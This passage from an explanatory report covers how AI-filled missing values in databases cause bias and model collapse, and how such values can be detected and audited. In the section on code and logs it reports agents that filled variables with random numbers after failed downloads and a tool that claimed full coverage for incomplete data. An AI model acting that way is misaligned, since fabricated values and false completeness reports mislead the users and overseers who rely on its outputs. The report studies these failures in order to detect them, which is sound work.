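Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 and found a breach of the accuracy principle, among other violations (Chiara, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, 2025). The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 because Ireland had jurisdiction, and did not rule on the alleged violations (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind.

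British guidance deals more directly with stored values. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), from the data protection regulator, accepts that an AI system's inferences about people need not always be correct. But an organisation's records should indicate that these inferences are "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" and include their provenance, which amounts to an imputation flag. People may also ask an organisation to add information countering an incorrect inference that could affect them, though they must first find out that the inference exists. The regulator has had this guidance under review since June 2025.

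## Do fabricated values contaminate the training of later models?

A company that has stored a year of customer moods may use them to train a model to fill in next year's. Without R, which marks the values that were actually observed, nobody can exclude the earlier model's guesses from the training data, so its errors can pass to the new model. Researchers have mostly studied an extreme version of this loop, called model collapse, in which models lose quality or diversity because they train repeatedly on model-generated data. Models trained on a table that gains some real values every year usually degrade much less.

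### Filling a table again and again

Suppose that every year 30% of a column's values are missing completely at random and a model fills every gap. Each year's model learns the column's average from the previous year's table, then adds a new error of d. The observed values have no bias, so only the fills carry the old error forward:

new bias = p × (old bias + d).

The table uses p = 0.3 and d = 0.1 standard deviations, and the first model learns from a year with no missing values.

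| Round | Bias in the table the model learned from | Bias of its fills | Bias of the new stored average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.130 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.139 | 0.042 |
| Limit | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.043 |

The bias settles at pd/(1 − p), or 0.043, compared with 0.03 after one round. The loop adds less than half to the original error because real observations make up 70% of each new table and pull the average back toward the true value.

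The loop multiplies the one-round bias by 1/(1 − p), which is 1.05 when 5% of the values are fabricated, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. At 100%, there are no real values to correct the average, and the bias grows by d every year without limit. This can happen in part of a column even if p is low overall. For example, if the northern region's server stays down for years and the model learns each region's average separately, it bases each new northern value on its earlier guesses.

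The loop can also run without retraining. Holtdirk and colleagues put similar rows of real survey answers into their prompts. If a company did the same with rows from an unflagged table, some of the examples given to the model could be fabricated. If the table flagged imputed values, the company could use only observed ones. The fills would still be off by d, but the bias would stay at 0.03.

Differences between groups can grow faster than averages. In an earlier example, a true gap of 10 percentage points became 16 in the stored column, because 30% of the values were fabricated and the model had tripled the gap among them. If the next model learns from that column and triples the gap again, its fabricated values differ by 48 points between the groups, and the stored gap rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 48 = 21.4 points. If this continues, the gap reaches 37 points in the sixth round and stops growing,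 because the model then gives the label to everyone with a missing value in one group and to nobody with a missing value in the other.

Tripling the gap every time is a pessimistic assumption. Models exaggerated gaps that much when they guessed survey answers from a person's demographics, but a model that had learned from the table would probably reproduce its gap more closely. If each model made the gap 1.5 times as large, the stored gap would be 11.5 points after one round and would eventually level off at 12.7.

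### When no real values remain

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in 2024. In their setting, each model learns only from its predecessor's output, so p is 1. A normal distribution shows what goes wrong:

1. Take n real values and calculate their mean and variance.
2. Draw n new values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Throw away the old values, calculate the mean and variance of the new ones, and repeat.

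A sample's own mean lies in the middle of the sample, so the values are on average slightly closer to it than to the true mean. If the variance is computed as the average squared distance from the sample mean, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original variance is left. The mean also drifts over those generations, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. For call lengths with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, that is more than six minutes.

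Larger samples slow the collapse. With 10,000 values per generation, the variance falls by only 1% in 100 generations. The usual correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, doesn't prevent the collapse. It keeps the expected variance constant only because a few chains with enormous variance balance the many in which it vanishes. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis (Ott, 2025), proves that the fitted distribution collapses unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use.

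Rare categories disappear first. If one record in 1,000 has a certain label and each generation has 1,000 records, the next generation has a 37% chance of containing no such record. If it contains none, a model that only reproduces the shares in its training data will never produce the label again.

### Keeping the old data

In most real settings, people keep the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that model collapse doesn't occur if each generation's synthetic data are added to the existing data instead of replacing them.

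Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, calculated how accumulating synthetic data affects an estimated average. The first batch is real, and every later batch comes from a model that has learned the average of the data so far. The k-th batch makes up 1/k of the data, so it adds 1/k² times the variance from the real data alone. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that variance. However many synthetic batches follow, the standard error is therefore at most 28% larger than with the real data alone. If each batch instead replaced the last, the variance would be 100 times as large after 100 equally noisy batches.

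This applies to errors due to chance. Keeping the old data slows the growth of a systematic error but doesn't stop it. If a model's guesses are always too high by d, the k-th batch adds d/k to the bias, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows slowly but without limit. The bias would be 1.9d after ten batches and 4.2d after a hundred, compared with 9d and 99d under replacement. If every new batch also contains some real values, as in the yearly table, the bias settles at the same pd/(1 − p).

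### What the theorists disagree about

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved results both for and against collapse under maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Their encouraging theorem applies to models that change smoothly with their parameters and can represent the true distribution. If the batch size n is large enough, the error after T generations is at most a constant times √(1/n), where the constant doesn't depend on T. The required batch size grows only as a power of log T. The share of real data can therefore shrink towards zero without a collapse.

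Barzilai and Shamir also constructed families of distributions that violate these assumptions. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though its training set still includes the real data. This refutes the claim that accumulating data always prevents collapse. But they designed these families to produce such failures, and they think neural networks mostly satisfy the assumptions, at least approximately.

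Dohmatob and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that even a small share of synthetic data does lasting damage, a result known as strong model collapse. Barzilai and Shamir describe the set-up as a single round of training in which some of the labels come from a predictor that differs from the true one. The earlier formula for gaps and slopes shows why more data may not help. If 1% of the labels follow a line whose slope is 0.5 too high, the fitted slope ends up 0.005 too high, even with a billion records.

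The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Barzilai and Shamir start from a model that would find the truth if it had enough real data, so its errors are due to chance. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a source that is consistently wrong in the same direction. "Collapse" also means different things in the two papers, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Strong collapse better describes an unflagged database, because a language model's guesses about calls it never saw can all be wrong in the same direction.

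### Learning without knowing which values are real

Amin and colleagues assume that the learner can't tell synthetic examples from real ones. Anyone who trains a model on a table that doesn't flag its fabricated values has the same problem. In each round of training, a fixed share of the new data comes from the previous model and the rest is real.

When the synthetic share is at most one half, the variance of an average falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, as it would with real data. Above one half, it falls much more slowly. At a synthetic share of 90%, halving the variance takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

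Amin and colleagues prove that a classifier's error can stop falling when more than half of its new labels come from the previous model. Suppose a model has to learn how long customers wait before they cancel, and its first cutoff is too high. Most of the new labels between the true cutoff and the wrong one will then support the wrong one, and standard training picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Amin and colleagues also describe methods that still learn the correct rule, but they ignore how much computation these would need.

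A column with 30% fabricated values is below the theory's safe limit of one half, but a subgroup within it may not be. The theory also assumes that the previous model is the only source of error. If the fabricated values have another source of error, some bias remains whatever their share.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, show that models can improve on contaminated data if fresh real data keep arriving. They analyse a simple language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context. If every round has n examples and a share p of them is synthetic, the expected squared error follows

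new error = E₀ + (1 − 1/n) × p² × old error,

where E₀ is the error after training on n real examples. For large n, the error settles near E₀/(1 − p²). That is 10% above E₀ when p is 0.3 and about five times E₀ when p is 0.9. With no fresh data at all, it rises to n × E₀, the error of a model that always produces the same word.

If the number of examples grows from round to round, the error falls to zero for any constant p below 1. It can still fall to zero if the real share shrinks, for example as 1/t in round t, as long as the number of examples grows roughly as t². Without fresh real data, a round of training can't improve the estimate. These results again concern chance errors, so a larger dataset would leave the bias in the yearly table at 0.043.

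### Four generations of medical reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested full replacement on medical records. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports and had it generate the same number of synthetic reports. Then they reset GPT-2 to its original state, trained it on the synthetic reports alone, and repeated this for four generations. Because they reset the model each time, the damage could only have come from the training data.

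The vocabulary of the reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. In the fourth generation, 95% of the reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample examined, though common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained.

A more modern model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently when trained in the same way on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. The number of different words it used rose from 11,195 at the start to 37,456 in the fourth generation. Many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Measuring only the variety of the vocabulary would have wrongly suggested that the notes were improving.

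#### False reassurance

A separate experiment used 9,781 chest X-rays. Each generation of an image-reading model trained on the same real X-rays but learned to describe them from the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports that declared "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality, tripled from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, while the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. In effect, the model was filling in "normal", the same error that hid 200 patients in the clinic example.

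Other figures from this experiment are hard to reconcile. In the fourth generation, 95.2% of the reports counted as normal, but 95.2% of the images also counted as showing a collapsed lung. Perhaps the scoring counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as detections. The 40.3% is therefore good evidence that false reassurance increased, but weaker evidence of how much.

Two physicians also edited 100 synthetic discharge summaries until they were acceptable. They had to change 57% of the text from the first generation of the model, which was trained on real summaries, and an average of 88% from the third and fourth. The model was already of little use before it was trained on synthetic summaries, so a stronger one might deteriorate further or take more generations to deteriorate.

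#### What helped

He and colleagues then tried three remedies, using GPT-2 and 5,000 X-ray reports per generation. The table shows the results after four generations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Before the loop, perplexity on real reports was about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in generated reports |
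|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

More synthetic data made the predictions worse. Mixing in 25% real data undid most of the damage, which fits the theory that a steady supply of real data limits the error. But the model still wrote with a vocabulary of only 43 words, so rare content can stay lost even when average predictions recover.

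The filter kept the 75% of synthetic reports that were most similar to real ones, and favoured unusual reports when selecting real ones. This more than doubled the vocabulary, to 93 words, but the original model had used thousands. He et al. conclude that substantial protection may require 50 to 75% real data, and they want hospitals to label generated text so that it can't enter training data unnoticed.

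They acknowledge that they accelerated the loop and that real contamination may be more gradual. Full replacement would require a hospital to delete every human-written report and never add another. A hospital where doctors correct half of the drafts is much closer to the later rows of the table, provided the doctors actually read the drafts.

### Screening text before training

A developer who suspects contamination could try to measure it before training. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for a whole collection of text that requires no knowledge of which model wrote the synthetic part. It combines three measurements:

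- the variety of the vocabulary
- how quickly the frequency of phrases falls off from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is, since they tend to disagree less about machine-written text.

The score is the collection's distance from a reference sample of human text, adjusted for how much the three measurements normally vary and how strongly they correlate. It increases with deviations in either direction, so it could in principle flag the glaucoma notes, whose vocabulary grew.

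In the main test, Myakala and colleagues mixed human-style sentences with repetitive templates in 36 collections of 20 documents each. The score ranked the collections by their synthetic share with a correlation of 0.93. The vocabulary measure alone did better, at 0.97, so combining it with other measures added nothing in this test. Myakala and colleagues note that crude templates are easy to detect with a vocabulary measure and that fluent text would be harder.

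They also tested text from four small language models. Given one synthetic and one clean document, the score identified the synthetic one 81 to 97% of the time, depending on the model. But each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind, and results varied considerably between repetitions.

False alarms are a risk with medical and legal text, which is naturally repetitive. A simple threshold that should have flagged 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of the clinical, legal and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text cut this to about 4%, although most of the "clean" documents came from templates too.

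In the last test, Myakala and colleagues examined whether removing suspicious text helps. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% synthetic and trained a small model on it. The model still learned all or nearly all of the facts, so there was no damage to repair. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the text deleted some of the facts, and the model's recall dropped to 75% in one version and 63% in the other.

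Myakala and colleagues didn't test text from repeated generations, and their method is for prose. A column that contains only "frustrated", "neutral" and "satisfied" has almost no vocabulary to measure, and the fabricated entries use the same three words as the real ones.

### How much current training data is synthetic?

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified. This estimate is a projection, and a page with one rewritten paragraph counts the same as a page with no human text. Wang also cites a roughly fourfold increase in AI text among top search results between 2023 and 2025. Bakshi and Chakraborty cite a 2024 estimate that language models had contributed to 5% of Wikipedia. In medicine, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their clinical workflows in 2024, according to figures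 that He and colleagues quote.

None of these figures is an estimate of p, because a page written by a model can be entirely accurate, and a developer can filter pages out before training. There appears to be no estimate of how many fabricated values have entered the training data of current models.

Wang models the spread of synthetic text as an epidemic in which models "infect" datasets and the datasets infect new models. In the baseline scenario, each infection leads to 2.6 others, so contamination persists. Several inputs are rough guesses, such as the assumption that 12% of platforms use detection software, and Wang calls the calibration illustrative. Contamination could also persist without models continuing to get worse.

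In Wang's 192 runs with GPT-2, the damage increased with the synthetic share of the training data. Mixing text from several models helped slightly when all of the data were synthetic, but made no measurable difference when half were real. Using several models to fill a table is therefore unlikely to make up for missing observations.

Fabricated values are probably more worrying in a company's own database than on the public web. One table of unflagged fabricated values barely affects a frontier model, because the model learns from so much other text, but a small model that predicts cancellations may learn from that table alone.

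### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also generate training data deliberately, and this can improve a model. Amin and colleagues note that careful selection of synthetic data can make collapse less likely or even reverse it. Barzilai and Shamir cite work in which a small amount of feedback from the truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse.

The benefit of filtering depends on the information the filter uses. Running a generated program or checking a generated proof by computer gives the developer new information about which outputs are right. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a check keeps all of those and rejects nine in ten of the wrong ones. Then 60 of every 64 remaining answers are correct, or about 94%, and a model trained on them can become better than the one that wrote them.

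No such check exists for a caller's mood when nobody transcribed the call. A filter could only test whether "frustrated" is plausible, and the model generated that value because it was plausible. The filter in the X-ray study had the same limitation, since it kept reports that resembled real ones, whether or not they were true.

Bakshi and Chakraborty analyse a filter meant to detect synthetic examples rather than wrong ones. If 30% of the training data are synthetic, and the filter removes half of them along with 10% of the real data, the synthetic share falls to 19%. The filter works less well as the model's output gets closer to real data, and they say that such filters have not yet been thoroughly evaluated. If generated values were labelled, curators could exclude them without having to guess which ones they were.

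### What falling pretraining loss can tell us

If contamination were already causing a general collapse, newer models should be getting worse at predicting real text, or at least have stopped improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) presents OpenAI's record of this ability. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly they do it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, then averaging the results. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

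OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then published Anthropic's record, which also shows a falling loss.

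There is some dispute about the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens might affect the curve. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up. Either could explain the acceleration, but neither suggests that models are getting worse. The records are strong evidence against a general stall, whatever share of the web is now synthetic.

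They are weaker evidence about rare facts, because the loss is an average. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare kind of knowledge, and a model's probability for those tokens falls from 50% to 0.1%. The model has practically lost that knowledge, but its average loss rises by only about 0.0006. At the current pace, general improvement would offset that rise in less than two days. Similarly, in the X-ray experiment, predictions were nearly back to normal, but the vocabulary was only 43 words.

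The result also depends on who wrote the test set. When He and colleagues trained GPT-2 only on synthetic reports, its perplexity was 211.5 on real reports but 1.08 on its own reports. A model can therefore get very good at predicting machine-written text while getting worse at predicting human text. If earlier models wrote part of OpenAI's test code, some of the improvement could come from this effect, though it seems unlikely to explain a trend that came with such large gains in what the models can do.

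Code is also a poor substitute for a customer database. A model that predicts the next line of a program very well may still learn, from a table whose fabricated values are unflagged, that callers without transcripts are usually frustrated. Testing this would require training successive models on such a table and comparing the values they fill in with true values recovered from the source.

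## How can fabricated values be found when nothing marks them?

Someone who inherits a database without R can sometimes recover part of R. If the source documents still exist, a person or a program can look up the values in them. If the documents are gone but the pipeline (the model, its prompts and its tools) still runs, its owner can test what it does when a value is missing. An analyst who has only the table must look for statistical traces, which are much less reliable.

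### Looking values up in the source

Source tracing means finding the passage that supports a stored value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes how software can do this for an invoice amount. The software searches for the exact text, then for similar text in case the formatting differs, and for a number near the expected label, such as "Amount Due:".

The label matters because an invented number can appear elsewhere in the document by chance. If an invoice contains 40 of the 90 two-digit numbers, a randomly invented two-digit number has a 44% chance of matching one of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) warns of a related error, in which a model attaches a real number to a made-up metric. A search for the number alone would find it and miss the error.

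Searching for the value doesn't work for "frustrated", because a frustrated caller may not use the word. Instead, we can ask the model to quote the text that supports the value. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) does this when collecting facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. The model must quote the source for every value or write that the source doesn't state it, and software rejects any value whose quotation isn't in the source. The model couldn't provide a valid quotation for ticket 2, because there is no call to quote from.

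This check confirms that the quotation exists, but not that it supports the value. A model could quote "Priority: high" as evidence of frustration, and someone would still have to notice that high priority doesn't imply frustration. Zhu and colleagues expect the check to expose most hallucinations but don't report a measured catch rate.

Source tracing also raises false alarms. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts and supporting passages from papers, then used software to compare the passages with the text of the PDFs. Between 6.1% and 7.7% of the passages had no close match, depending on how strict the comparison was. Without passages from tables and figures, the range was 0.6% to 1.4%. The paper calls these hallucination rates, but software that converts a PDF to text often scrambles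 tables, so some of the unmatched passages may have been correct.

Few systems report where they found a value. In the LlamaIndex benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose models and coding agents return no locations by default. The best specialised product, LlamaIndex's own, scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but 46.4% for marking the exact words. A reviewer would often have the right page but still need to search it for the value.

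Tracing a value to its source can't detect an error in the source itself. If an AI scribe invents an aspirin allergy and another model copies it from the note into a database, the database entry will match the note. Only the recording of the consultation would show that the allergy was invented.

Sometimes asking for the source is enough. *Can I trust this paper?* recounts how a journal editor, T. Miyakawa, asked for the data behind 41 articles with suspiciously beautiful results. Of these, 21 were withdrawn, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results.

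#### How many values to check

Checking every value by hand is too expensive for a large database, but a random audit sample can limit the fabricated share. If a share p of the values is fabricated, the chance that n random checks find no fabrications is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of values are fabricated, the chance that 300 random checks find none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 random checks find nothing, the fabricated share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, if n checks find nothing, the limit is about 3/n, however large the database is.

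| Fabricated share to rule out | Random checks needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If the audit does find fabrications, it gives an estimate of their share. Six in 300 would suggest 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The limit applies to the column as a whole, and the limit for any one part can be much weaker. If the northern region supplies 5% of the records, only about 15 of the 300 checks fall there, and 15 clean checks rule out only a fabricated share above 18%. An auditor who suspects fabrication in the northern records should draw a separate sample from them.

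The checks should also come from many documents, because a failed download can lead a model to invent every value for a document. When that happens, 300 checks made up of thirty fields from each of ten documents are worth closer to ten checks, and ten clean checks only rule out a fabricated share above 26%. The auditor's mistakes matter less. If the auditor notices only 80% of fabrications, the limit from 300 independent clean checks rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

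### Testing the pipeline

In a known-empty test, a tester runs the pipeline on documents in which a field certainly has no value and counts how often the pipeline fills it anyway. A company could make such documents by deleting the transcripts from real tickets. To make them in bulk, it could borrow a method from Zhang and colleagues, who choose the records for a long list first and then have software turn them into a PDF. They therefore know every value in advance, and a tester could use the same method to leave chosen fields blank.

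This test estimates f, the chance that the pipeline fills a gap. If the pipeline leaves all 100 empty fields blank, f is below about 3%. If 5% of real documents lack the value, the fabricated share is below 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. An audit of stored values would need about 2,000 checks that find no fabrication to show the same.

How much this test saves depends on how closely the gaps in its documents resemble real ones. Sonnet's PhantomFill results, for example, differed sharply between social-media posts and support tickets. A pipeline that handles a deleted transcript correctly may still total a truncated file as if it were complete, so the test should include truncated files and empty search results. The test measures the pipeline as it runs today, which may not be the version that filled the database last year, and it doesn't identify any fabricated cells.

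#### Running it again

Repeating the extraction can show which cells may be fabricated, because a value that the model reads from a transcript should stay the same between runs, while a guess may change. With the earlier 60/30/10 split between the three moods on ticket 2, five runs would all agree only 8% of the time, so they would expose 92% of such guesses.

Rerunning the model misses guesses that stay the same in every run, such as the consistent wrong answers in van Buuren's experiment. It also flags genuine values when the source is ambiguous.

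A different model can expose some of the stable guesses. When Zhang and colleagues prepared the correct answers for their benchmark's real documents, they compared systems from several model families, because systems from the same family share mistakes. They provisionally accepted a value, or a blank, when every system agreed. When the systems disagreed, the researchers checked whether the field's description allowed more than one reading before attributing the disagreement to a model's error. But models from different families learn from similar text, so they might all guess that a customer with three earlier contacts is frustrated.

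A company could also add an escape value to its form before rerunning its old documents. If the model uses escape values, as GPT-5.5 did in PhantomFill, the company could start by checking the cells that changed to that value.

#### Reading the code and the logs

When an agent writes its own analysis code, the code can contain direct evidence of fabrication. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for climate and earth science. After failed downloads, agents used random-number generators to fill variables named like climate-model output. The group's software now scans an agent's code before running it and blocks this pattern, and the rule has already caught real cases. The group also proposes checking for results typed directly into the code.

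Random numbers have legitimate uses, such as simulations, so the scan has to account for what the numbers represent. It also can't detect a value that the model writes in ordinary text. One system's answer put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the coast, although none of the data the system had received contained a distance. The figure was roughly right, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from figures that came from data.

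A rerun would also miss some incidents. In one case, a tool received a request for data up to a future date, returned only what existed so far, and reported full coverage. It then stored the short file as if it covered the whole period, so later requests would get the same incomplete data. To catch such errors, a rerun has to fetch the data afresh and compare what arrived with what the agent requested.

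Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that their catalogue can't show how common these failures are. They also cite an experiment in which a language model looked for planted flaws in the methods of AI-run research. The model's accuracy was 55% when it had only the paper and 82% when it also had the code and logs.

### Looking for traces in the table

The simplest trace in a table is the absence of gaps. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three models summary statistics about Japanese hip-fracture patients and asked each for a table of 1,000 patients. None of the tables had a missing value. In the real database, 49% of otherwise eligible records lacked at least one of the 12 variables. (The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the statistics came from complete records.)

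A sudden drop in missing values is stronger evidence of fabrication than a complete column. If 30% of moods were blank until March and none have been since, and only the software changed, then about 30% of the recent moods are probably fabricated. This inference fails if the company also started transcribing every call in March, and it can't be made for a column that a model has filled from the beginning.

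#### Digits, spread and relationships

A model that keeps guessing the same call length creates a spike at that value, and one that guesses round numbers creates too many final zeros. Digit tests are used to find such patterns. Under Benford's law, about 30% of values begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9 in many datasets that span several orders of magnitude, such as company revenues. The law doesn't apply to adults' ages. The last digits of precise measurements are usually spread evenly, but the hip-fracture patients' scores for daily activities come only in multiples of five, so an uneven spread there isn't evidence of fabrication.

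Digit tests can work very well with suitable data. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* reports near-perfect detection when software compared digit frequencies in 100 real tumour samples and 50 fake ones, some of them made by imputation. But the software learned from samples labelled as real or fake, and an analyst with one unflagged column has no such samples.

Too little variation is another warning sign. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026), an older model, gpt-4-turbo, answered a personality questionnaire 150 times as an Italian student. Its answers to several questions hardly varied, while real students' answers typically had a standard deviation above 1.2. Describing a different student each time increased the variation, but not to the human level.

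Invented values can also be spread too evenly. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o invented 6,166 surgical records. The ages ranged from 18 to 89 with a mean of 53.5, and the weights from 45 to 149 kg with a mean of 97.4. Both means are almost in the middle of the range, as they would be if every value were equally likely. A histogram of either variable would probably look very different from a real hospital's, although the paper calls the means and ranges plausible.

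Relationships between columns can be too clean, but they can also be too weak. The table shows three correlations from the hip-fracture study.

| Correlation between | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Days until rehabilitation and days until surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
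| Daily-activity scores at admission and discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

In Claude's table, the other columns explained 63% of the variation in the discharge score, compared with 26% among real patients. An analyst without the real figures couldn't tell that 63% was too high or that 0.02 was too low. Data from before the company started using the model could provide a baseline.

Logical rules can be checked without a baseline. For example, line items should add up to the subtotal, and an invoice's date should come before its due date. When Momosaki and colleagues checked whether each patient's rehabilitation could fit into the hospital stay, 24 of Claude's 1,000 records failed, but none of GPT's or Gemini's did. The rule missed more than 99% of the 3,000 invented patients.

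*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean is mathematically possible for the sample size. The mean of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05, so an agent that reports 3.47 can't have calculated it correctly from 20 ratings. The test can't detect fabricated cells when software has calculated the mean from them, because such a mean is always possible.

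#### Tests on model-generated data

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of these signs in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*. They had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 found signs of fabrication, including names that didn't match the patient's gender, first visits at weekends and repetitive last digits. They then gave a customised version of GPT-4o detailed instructions for avoiding such signs. Only 14 of 304 tests found signs of fabrication in its 12 datasets, and four datasets passed as authentic.

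A model that fills in a form hasn't been told to evade forensic tests, so the first result is closer to the usual case. But newer models may leave fewer traces even without that instruction. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained software to recognise fabricated papers on language technology from their results tables. The invented tables repeated values more often, had more neatly sorted columns and used fewer decimal places. The software also used a small language model to measure how predictable the digits were compared with the table's labels.

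The best version of the detector identified 93% of papers written by GPT-4o, while wrongly flagging about 5% of human ones. At the same false positive rate, it detected only 22% of papers by GPT-5.2, whose papers weren't in its training data. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables, half of them invented, did only moderately better than chance.

In both studies, every value in the fabricated tables was invented, whereas a database may have only a few fabricated values among many real ones. Suppose 10% of real call lengths and 30% of invented ones end in zero. If 2% of the column is fabricated, the share ending in zero rises to only 10.4%. In 10,000 records, chance alone typically moves that share by 0.3 points, so the test would probably find nothing. If 30% of the column were fabricated, the share would be 16%, and the test would clearly detect the difference.

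### From flagged values to a fabricated share

Even with a good detector, most of the flagged values can be genuine. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 values are fabricated, and that a detector flags 90% of the fabricated values (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the genuine ones unflagged (its specificity). On average, it would flag 180 fabricated values and 490 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
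|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged values, or 27%, are fabricated. Deleting all the flagged values would also remove 490 genuine ones. If 30% of the column were fabricated, 89% of the values flagged by the same detector would be fabricated.

The flags are still useful if the source documents exist. Checking the 670 flagged values against them would find 180 of the 200 fabrications, with a fifteenth of the work of checking all 10,000.

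The number of flags can also reveal the fabricated share without showing which flags are correct. The flagged share is

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If 6.7% of cells are flagged, the estimated share of fabricated cells is p = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2%. Estimating this share is easier than identifying the fabricated cells because it requires only the expected number of false alarms, which the formula subtracts.

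The estimated share is very sensitive to the specificity when few values are fabricated. If the true specificity were 94%, the same flags would imply a share of 0.8%, and if it were 96%, they would imply 3.1%. Measuring the specificity on 1,000 genuine values would give a 95% interval for the share from about 0.3% to 3.7%. If the sources are available, checking 1,000 random values from the column against them and counting the fabrications would be more precise. Finding 20 would give an interval from 1.2% to 3.1%. The formula is more useful when the sources are gone but genuine values survive from before the company used a model.

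An outdated sensitivity can also distort the estimate. If GPT-5.2 wrote 2% of a collection of papers, and someone applied the table detector using the sensitivity measured on GPT-4o, the formula would give 0.4%. Huang and colleagues warn against reading their detector's output as an estimate of how common fabrication is.

Some fabricated cells can't be detected from the stored value alone, because a guess can match a genuine entry exactly, as on tickets 2 and 3. If 2% of a million mood values were fabricated, an audit of 300 random tickets could estimate that share, but it would identify only about six of the 20,000 fabricated cells.

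## What must a provenance flag record?

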